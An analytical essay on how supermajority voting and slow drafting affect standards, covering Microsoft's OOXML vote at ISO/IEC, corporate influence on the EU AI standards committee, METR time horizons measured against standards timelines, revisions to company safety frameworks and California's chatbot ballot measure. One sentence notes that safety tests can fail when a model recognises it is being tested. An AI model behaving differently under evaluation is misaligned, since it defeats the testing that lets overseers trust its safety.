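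The best coalition size also depends on what members want. If four of the nine disliked the change so much that each demanded an extra €30 million, the company would do best to pay only the other five. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out how the best size varies with preferences and found that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, acknowledged the error and fixed the condition by assuming that the winning buyer doesn't pay every member of its coalition. Their main finding, that larger coalitions can be cheaper, still holds.

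### The votes on Microsoft's document format

The best-known dispute over capture at ISO and IEC concerned Office Open XML, the format in which Microsoft Office saves documents. In the mid-2000s, some governments wanted to keep their files in formats that any software company could use. IBM and Sun Microsystems backed a rival format, OpenDocument, which became an international standard in 2006. Microsoft submitted its own format to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which approved it and sent it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure. The national bodies therefore received a finished text of about 6,000 pages.

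The first ballot lasted five months and ended on 2 September 2007. The draft met neither of the voting requirements, according to the ISO announcement quoted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. ISO (2008) announced the following spring that the draft had met both after national bodies had a chance to reconsider their votes.

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members' votes in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
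| Negative votes among all votes | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the first result as a success, noting that 51 members, or 74 per cent of those whose votes counted, supported the format. The other 18 voted against, and if one of them had voted yes, the draft would have met the limit on negative votes. It was further from meeting the two-thirds condition. The participating members split 17 to 15, with nine abstaining, so five of the opponents would have had to switch. The other national bodies voted 34 to 3 in favour.

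Under simple majority rule, these votes would have approved the format in September. The supermajority conditions therefore stopped it at first, although both sides might have lobbied differently under another rule.

The narrow lead among participating members also depended on newcomers. The number of participating members rose from about 30 to 41 in the months before the ballot, and most of the new members voted yes. Critics accused Microsoft of recruiting them. If ten of the 17 yes votes came from newcomers, the established members opposed the format by 15 to 7.

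Groseclose and Snyder's model assumes a fixed set of voters, so it leaves out the possibility of winning by adding new ones. Starting from 7 votes in favour and 15 against, a company would need nine new supporters to win a simple majority but 23 to reach two thirds. A high threshold therefore makes it much harder to pass a text by packing the committee, but easier to block one. If the established members had favoured the format by 15 to 7, one new opponent could have defeated it under the two-thirds rule, compared with eight under simple majority.

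Joining a committee to vote yes doesn't prove capture. Offices in many countries used Microsoft software, so they had their own reason to want the format standardised, and IBM was lobbying against it. The clearest evidence of improper influence comes from Sweden, where more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted yes. Microsoft later confirmed that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote, and called this a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. ISO's threshold didn't affect this, because each country decides its position under its own rules.

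National bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes. According to EDRi's *OOXML*, the standards bodies of New Zealand and France suggested publishing the text as a technical report, which would have given countries more time to work on it. Ecma instead proposed hundreds of changes, and national delegations met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider them. They settled most of the changes in a single paper ballot without discussing each one. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. By the 29 March deadline, participating members supported the format 24 to 8. Only countries that had taken part in the first ballot could vote again, so another wave of new members would not have helped either side.

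Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. An appeal needed the support of two thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's technical boards to go further, and none received enough, according to the announcement reprinted in Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*. Opponents had used a supermajority rule to stop the format in September, but the appeals rule required them to win a supermajority. ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

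If the approval was capture, the threshold delayed it by about seven months and made it harder, but did not prevent it. Microsoft had to gain at least five more votes among participating members and accept changes to the text, including one that separated features needed only for old documents from the version meant for new ones. The delay therefore let critics influence the standard even though they lost the vote.

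### Who sits on the European AI committee

In CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), individual experts write the drafts and national standards bodies vote on them. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one, mainly from LinkedIn profiles. It identified 143 people:

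| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

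Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two groups together and concludes that business interests hold 55 per cent of the places. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and the Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants may well be overrepresented on the list, since they have a commercial reason to advertise their membership online and civil servants don't, but the investigators saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

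The European Commission has given two different accounts of who participates. In January 2025, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants, which it considered natural for highly technical work. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The reply said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform that the public can't access.

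The two counts may be compatible. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, Corporate Europe Observatory's list would give a similar result, because only 38 per cent of the people on it worked directly for corporations. The main disagreement would then be about whom the consultants represent, which neither count can settle because consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

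In their own answer, which the Commission attached to its reply, CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about this work, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also point out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but they don't address the composition of the committee.

### How companies reach the national votes

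The share of corporate experts on JTC 21 doesn't translate directly into votes, because each national body forms its position in its own committee and its delegates must keep to that position. The four European organisations that EU law recognises as representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote.

Companies with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and that only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. It also reports that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. An anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from participants from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. A company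 could influence several votes at once in this way, but these accounts don't show that any national body has voted against the wishes of most of its members.

Weighting votes by population limits what a company can gain this way. Ireland has little more than 1 per cent of the population of the 29 Blue-type countries. Under CEN's rules, a company working through the smallest countries would need 14 of them to block a draft that the EU had requested, whereas Germany, France and Austria could block it by themselves. At ISO and IEC, every country's vote counts equally, so the newcomers in 2007 were as useful to Microsoft as the largest countries. But weighting by population also makes a few large national committees much more valuable to lobbyists.

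### Influence over the draft

A company that writes the draft may not need to influence the vote. Suppose the nine members who prefer levels from 10 to 90 have no standard yet, which counts as level 0. An editor who wants weak tests submits a draft at level 30. Eight members prefer it to having no standard, so it passes under both simple majority and the seven-vote rule. Under simple majority, the committee could later raise the standard to 50. Under the seven-vote rule, the standard would stay at 30 because only six members want it stricter.

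Few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five do the writing. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, says that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the easier it is for them to comply. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have small groups finish some delayed drafts, which gave each remaining author more influence.

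Some drafts also begin as international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. It found named editors for seven of those texts, and six of the editors worked for companies.

The best-documented dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A Microsoft employee edited it and later became the JTC 21 editor for the corresponding European work. Some participants wanted to adopt it as the European standard for quality management. Others objected that it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company following the ISO definition could weigh harm to people against its own profits.

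This is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. ISO had defined risk in terms of an organisation's objectives for years before it wrote any AI standards, so Microsoft's editor didn't invent the definition. The attempt to adopt the standard unchanged also failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. But the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of welcoming such delays.

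Participants and the Commission stopped this text long before a formal vote. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The Commission has seven observers registered in JTC 21, and when it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope and the level of detail in the requirements. After the vote, the Commission can still veto a standard by refusing to cite it. But it says it can't interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, so a draft could be legally adequate and still favour its authors.

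### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it didn't hold the experts' affiliations, because the internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that draft standards are not yet part of EU law, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The complainant had suggested using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. The Commission answered that those rules ban conflicts of interest, which would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument for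 letting companies take part, but it gives little reason not to disclose which experts work for them.

In April, Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

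Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, a request announced on 27 November. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Commission doesn't run the standards bodies. The proposed new regulation on standards could have more force, since it includes transparency and accountability requirements, according to EUbusiness.

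### Telling the two kinds of capture apart

A company can capture a standard by influencing votes or by writing the draft, and the two should leave different evidence. If it influences votes, the ballots should be close, and national positions should shift after it joins or lobbies the national committees. The 2007 ballot on Office Open XML fits this description. If the company writes the draft, the ballot may be nearly unanimous, and the evidence will be in the text. Unanimity alone doesn't show capture, because a good draft also passes easily.

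To test for influence over votes, a researcher would need each country's vote and the membership of its national committee over time. The most useful cases would be countries that voted against the wishes of most established members of their committees. To test for influence over drafting, the researcher would need every version of a draft, along with each expert's contributions and employer. The researcher could then check whose wording survived, and whether drafts with corporate editors contain fewer firm requirements than others in the same committee. Companies probably choose to edit the standards that affect them most, so the comparison would have to allow for differences in subject.

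Changing the threshold would also help to distinguish a company's influence over votes from its influence over drafting. If a body raised its threshold and the company's proposals began to fail, the company had probably depended on winning votes. If the same wording continued to pass by large margins, the company's influence probably came from drafting.

Researchers can't get most of this evidence for JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. Researchers can at least compare the published European quality management standard, EN 18286, with ISO/IEC 42001 line by line. That would show how much of the international text was kept, but not who argued for keeping it.

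## Whether AI standards have kept pace with capabilities

Whether a revision every few years is often enough depends on how much AI changes in between. The most widely cited measure of that change is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks that human experts have also attempted, and records how long the experts took. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

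Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

At this rate a year contains 12/3.6 = 3.3 doublings, so the horizon grows about tenfold. The same arithmetic works for the intervals at which standards bodies act:

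| Interval | What takes that long | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | The two ballots at ISO and IEC | 1.2 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 year | | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 3 years | An ISO project at its normal time limit | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 4 years | The Commission's target for the average European standard | 13 | 10,000-fold |
| 5 years | The longest wait for a new ISO or IEC standard's first review | 17 | 100,000-fold |
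| 6 years | The average European standard today | 20 | 1,000,000-fold |

Reading the lower rows as forecasts would be a mistake. After six more years at this rate, a model would complete tasks that take a person about 14,000 working years, and it is hard to say what such a task would be. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the figure of 3.6 months is wrong by up to 10 per cent, growth is between 8-fold and 13-fold over one year, and between 300,000-fold and 5 million-fold over six years.

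The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that is only about four months of progress, which matters little when the standard is several years old.

### Why longer tasks don't make every standard obsolete

Doublings of an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,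 although both are tenfold increases.

The time horizon also measures performance on tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on those. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

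Everyday work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, gaps of that size amount to 18 or 19 months of progress, so judging by their size alone, a four-year-old standard would still be far behind. But Naam adds that the gap is growing, which would mean that capabilities on real work double more slowly than METR's rate.

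The conversion is best read as a measure of how much a standard's drafters would have had to foresee. None of these figures measures danger, since a model that can finish a 27-hour programming task may know little about pathogens, and one that does know about them may have effective safeguards. The figures also don't measure obsolescence, which depends on what the standard requires. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days works equally well for models with one-hour and 27-hour horizons, but a list of programming tasks that were too hard for any model in 2025 might be useless a year later.

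### The European timetable

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, according to the European Parliament. They missed that deadline and then a second one, August 2025, which the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC had already said in April 2025 that the work would continue into 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported. The first drafts still faced editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes.

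On 30 September 2025, the two organisations' Technical Board stopped their AI committee from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards ends and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Some of the postponed proposals responded to market demand. The committee was so far behind on standards for systems the law already covered that it had to postpone work on anything newer.

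Two weeks later the board adopted two exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

- CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry and leave the comments for the next version.
- Small groups of experts who were already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

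The second measure caused most of the trouble. Working groups normally write a draft together and settle objections as they go, but under this measure most members would see a nearly finished text. Several key participants objected, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. ETUC reported that the committee's chair then prepared a plan meant to carry out the decisions while taking the experts' concerns into account.

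Under the first measure, a mistake that commenters find during the enquiry can still enter the published standard, and the committee then needs a supermajority to remove it. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, but the committee will have to persuade any members who have come to favour the mistaken text.

By late October 2026, only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready for companies to rely on. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, lists the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness standard as still in development.

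Meanwhile, legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that standards were missing. Another, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, was that countries had been slow to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act.

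The postponement gives the standards time to catch up with the law, but AI capabilities keep advancing in the meantime. Sixteen months is long enough for the models' time horizon to double 4.4 times, so by December 2027 it could be about 22 times what it was on the original date.

No harmonised standard covers the models that METR tests. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to the code of practice. If it made the request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, companies could start relying on the standard around June 2030.

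### How much of the delay the vote can explain

EN 18286 is the only requested standard to have completed the whole process, so its dates best show how much of the delay came from each stage. The working group agreed on a draft in October 2025, according to ETUC, and the enquiry closed in January. The enquiry seems to have opened on 30 October, based on a list from ISS, Serbia's standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* puts the approval in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives the dates of adoption and citation.

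| Stage | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the Commission's request | 14 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Preparing the enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Enquiry, with comments and a vote | 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Handling comments, approval and adoption | 12 July 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| The Commission's assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

Drafting took about 70 per cent of the 41 months. The original timetable allowed 23 months for the whole process, so the deadline passed six months before the national bodies had a draft to vote on. A blocking minority therefore could not have directly caused the missed deadline.

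Voting took little time. Even if an eight-week formal vote followed the enquiry, the two together would take up 20 weeks, or 11 per cent of the total. A simple majority rule would not have shortened either period.

The supermajority rule is more likely to have caused delay indirectly, by making drafters spend time satisfying objectors. The committee spent more than a year arguing over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European text, and a simple majority might have ended that argument sooner. If that had saved a full year, EN 18286 would have appeared in July 2025, still three months after the deadline. If half of the time spent on comments and approval also went into satisfying a possible blocking minority, the rule could explain at most about 15 of the 41 months.

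That estimate is probably too high. The argument was partly about law, and a majority that quickly adopted the international standard would have had to start again once the Commission rejected it. The working group also operates by consensus and might well continue to do so under a lower threshold. It finally agreed on its draft unanimously.

Several other causes had nothing to do with voting. The Commission made its request 14 months before the AI Act was published, so the experts had no final law to work from for nearly half of the drafting period. A presentation on the Council of the EU's website lists the technical complexity of the standards, the time needed for consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before the deadline, and found problems with how they fitted together.

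Progress also varied widely under the same rule. In November 2025, when the quality management draft was out for enquiry, the same committee had not yet produced working drafts on dataset quality or managing bias. It expected them in December, more than two and a half years after the Commission's request. National bodies would vote on all three texts under the same conditions, so the threshold can't explain why one was so far ahead.

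The Omnibus also needed a supermajority in the Council, yet it took effect just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. But changing a date is much easier than working out how to measure bias.

CEN and CENELEC have since tried to speed up their ordinary procedure. From the last quarter of 2026, a formal vote will take four weeks. From early 2027, standards will by default be published straight after a successful enquiry, provided the committee has considered all comments and agreed no technical changes, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. If the committee doesn't respond within six weeks, publication will go ahead. Experts will also be able to start drafting during the vote on whether to begin the project. Like the Commission's proposed regulation on standards, these changes do not alter the thresholds. They might save a few months, but most of the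 29 months of drafting would remain.

### The international standards

ISO and IEC began publishing AI standards before their European counterparts and have published more of them. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023. The committee started work on it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but companies can still use it because its requirements mostly concern assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting mistakes, rather than how any particular model works.

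The documents that make such a standard usable took longer. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, followed in 2025. Guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 was still in development that November, according to ETUC. If the committee chose the longest permitted review period, ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to be reviewed until the end of 2028.

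AI vocabulary standards have become outdated faster. ISO/IEC 22989 defined the basic terms of AI in 2022, just before chatbots became a mass product, and the committee later began an amendment on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The same problem then recurred with agents. After its meeting in Sydney in October 2025, the committee still listed amendments covering agents as future projects, for both ISO/IEC 22989 and a related standard on machine learning, although developers had already been selling agents for months.

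Starting work of this kind normally takes only a simple majority, so the two-thirds and one-quarter conditions don't explain why the committee took until late 2025 to plan it. Those conditions could still delay or block the finished amendments, but definitions seldom burden a company much, so companies may have little reason to fight over them.

Test methods were further behind. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the committee was still working on documents about red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and about judging the quality of AI-generated text. Both were to be Technical Specifications, which are easier to pass because they skip the enquiry and its limit on negative votes. The committee had still finished neither, although it may not have started on them straight after ChatGPT's release.

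### Texts that nobody else votes on

If voting were the main obstacle to keeping standards current, safety documents that need no vote should keep up with capabilities much better. AI companies revise their own safety frameworks far more often than standards bodies revise standards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had replaced it at least five times by July 2026, about once every seven months. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version 16 months later. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

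Even in seven months the time horizon doubles about twice, so it roughly quadruples between versions of Anthropic's policy. In the time a typical European standard takes, it would grow a millionfold. A company has advantages besides not needing a vote, since it writes for one organisation, has all its experts in the same place and need not translate the result into legal requirements.

Frequent revisions have not always made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions extended its framework, for example to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But the second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

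Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to hold back a model if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened that commitment by separating what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moving some of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. But the new version also committed the company to publish a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of the reports in some cases.

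Supporters of high thresholds fear this kind of change, and nobody outside the company could veto it. A rule requiring outside consent might have preserved the commitment, but it might also have delayed the new reporting duties. A company facing such a rule would probably also have promised less in 2023.

AI progress can overtake even a recent text within months. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. By early November, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company had already met it.

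Her argument relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which readers can check only in part. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A threshold exists to trigger further action, so crossing it doesn't mean the text has failed. The problem is that people can't agree on whether it has been crossed, and the company that further action would burden holds the evidence.

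The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models falls between a company policy and a standard. The experts who wrote it consulted hundreds of participants but didn't need to win a vote among them. They started in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act. The work took roughly nine months, compared with 38 months for EN 18286 up to its adoption. But the code leaves far more technical detail to companies, so a standards committee that gave up its ballots would save less time than this difference suggests.

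### Which parts go out of date first

Fixed tests age fastest, and the doubling time gives a rough idea of how fast. Suppose models have a time horizon of H hours and a test consists of software tasks that take an expert T hours. If the trend continues, models will pass half of the test after

3.6 × log₂(T/H) months

If the horizon starts at 27 hours, a test made of 108-hour tasks would reach that point in about seven months. For the test to last a year, each task would have to take an expert nearly seven weeks. For it to last the four years that the Commission hopes a standard will take to develop, each task would have to take about 140 working years. No committee could write such a test or find people to check the answers.

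This applies to tests that measure what a model can do. Tests of whether it behaves safely can fail for other reasons, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. A committee can make either kind last longer by specifying how to build the test instead of which questions to ask. It could require, for example, that testers use tasks the best current models fail and replace them every six months. The standard would then stay the same while the tests changed, although two companies' tests might differ in difficulty.

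Numerical thresholds, such as the AI Act's training compute threshold, and lists of covered systems come next. These passages are at least short, so a committee can find and replace them.

EN 18286 consists mostly of management processes, which age more slowly. CEN-CENELEC describes it as turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes for areas such as risk management, human oversight and data quality. A company can follow most of these processes whatever its models can do, but they also contain assumptions about the technology. Requiring a person to review each result is realistic when a chatbot answers questions, but much less so when an agent works for a day without stopping. And a company that assesses its models just before selling them would miss the risks of using them internally to speed up its research, which is the situation METR examined at Anthropic.

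In Tamura's Japanese data, management standards were relatively short-lived and measurement standards long-lived, which is a reason not to rely too much on this ranking. But most of those standards concern things that don't improve in response to being measured. A method for testing the strength of steel still works after manufacturers make better steel, whereas an AI test can lose its value once developers train their models on similar tasks.

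European drafters can't rely only on material that dates slowly, because the European Commission's criteria for harmonised standards push them towards exact tests and limits, which need revising most often. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether a standard's tests are reproducible and its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also prefers requirements on the product to requirements on the company's competence or resources. These conditions are sensible because a harmonised standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance, which almost anyone could claim if the standard were vague.

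## The dispute over a two-thirds clause in California's chatbot safety measure

Most arguments about supermajority rules concern voting rules in general, but in early 2026 Californians argued about one in a ballot measure to protect children who use chatbots. The legislature could have amended the measure only by a two-thirds vote.

In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law, called an initiative, to the voters, who decide by simple majority. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed an initiative on chatbots in October 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill it had sponsored. In December OpenAI filed a rival initiative, which CalMatters reported largely reflected existing law. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

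The merged measure would have required developers to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It left enforcement to the state's attorney general. Common Sense Media's original version would also have let families sue, but the merged measure dropped that provision, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

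### Between an ordinary law and the default

The official text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), allowed an amendment only if two thirds of the members of each house voted for it, the governor signed it, and it was consistent with the measure's purposes and furthered them. An amendment therefore needed 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 27 in the 40-member Senate, and an absence had the same effect as a vote against.

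The two-thirds clause was stricter than the rule for ordinary laws, which need only 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, but looser than California's default for initiatives. Under the state constitution, voters must approve any change the legislature makes to an initiative unless the initiative waives that requirement, as Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains. Without the clause, even a small correction would have had to wait for a statewide election. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes two thirds as the rule for other ballot measures too, but each initiative's drafters decide whether to waive the default and on what terms.

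Taken literally, the clause also made the governor's veto final. The legislature can override a veto of an ordinary bill with a two-thirds vote, though it hasn't done so for more than 40 years.

The measure's official text amends a chapter of the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary statute, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a statutory initiative. But CalMatters and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* both reported that it would amend the state constitution, which would set an even higher bar for changes. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, objected that a constitutional amendment would make the rules unnecessarily hard to update. His objection still holds in a weaker form, because his own law could be amended by simple majority.

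Some updates would not have needed a vote, because the attorney general would have written the rules for audits and decided which incidents people could report. But the measure fixed the penalties and the kinds of system it covered. It applied to systems that mainly simulate human conversation, so an agent that carries out tasks with little conversation might not have been covered.

### The critics and the sponsors

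Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), from eight groups working on technology and children's safety, sent their objections to four legislative committee chairs on 4 February. One objection was that the measure would lock in the law "even as the technology races forward". They accepted that the two-thirds clause would give developers certainty, but argued that it would do so by sacrificing stronger protection for the public.

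John Bennett, one of the signatories, suspected that this was why OpenAI had sought a deal on a ballot measure. In the interview LAist published, he said legislators would be unable to return "in a year or two" to deal with new dangers.

The objection to the two-thirds clause was more serious because critics also thought the measure was too weak to begin with. The measure defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which left out emotional distress. It also kept the full audit reports confidential and restricted class actions. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI in March to withdraw the measure, partly because it would make overly narrow protections hard to change.

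The sponsors mostly defended the measure as a whole. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) said that children needed protection urgently and that competing measures would confuse voters, but it didn't mention the amendment clause. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told KQED that the company needed to build public trust and that he hoped other states would copy the measure. The official text contains a more ambitious aim: "California needs standards that can keep pace with today's technology".

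A defender of the clause could argue that it gave legislators more freedom than the default, while still protecting children if technology companies later persuaded a narrow majority to support weakening the law. Child safety advocates had some reason to worry about this, since industry lobbyists had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

But the measure also required amendments to further its purposes, which would already have ruled out most attempts to weaken it. If courts enforced that requirement, the two-thirds threshold would mainly have made the law harder to strengthen. It would have added protection only against changes whose effect was disputed, such as replacing one kind of safeguard with another.

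### How the measure failed

The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures. The California Secretary of State (2026) cleared the petition for circulation on 10 February and recorded its failure on 21 August. Hackeling (2026) wrote in the official notice, in *Initiative*, that the sponsors had submitted too few signatures. They probably never reached a quarter of their target, since the Secretary of State's list records that milestone for another failed petition but not for this one.

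They may simply have preferred legislation. When they announced the measure, Common Sense Media founder James Steyer told Axios that a fast-tracked law would save them the cost of a ballot campaign. In March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) praised new bills by Padilla and two Assembly members.

One of these became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits, as the failed initiative would have, but unlike the initiative it lets families sue over some of its new requirements, including those on crisis referrals and harmful outputs.

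The ballot measure may have pushed legislators to act, because they would have found it hard to amend if voters had adopted it. However, initiatives had to qualify for the November 2026 ballot by 25 June. The legislature passed Adam's Law more than two months later, so any pressure from the measure had weakened by then.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that Adam's Law changed part of the 2025 chatbot law, which had taken effect only in January 2026. Legislators therefore updated the state's chatbot rules within nine months, sooner than the year or two Bennett had in mind.

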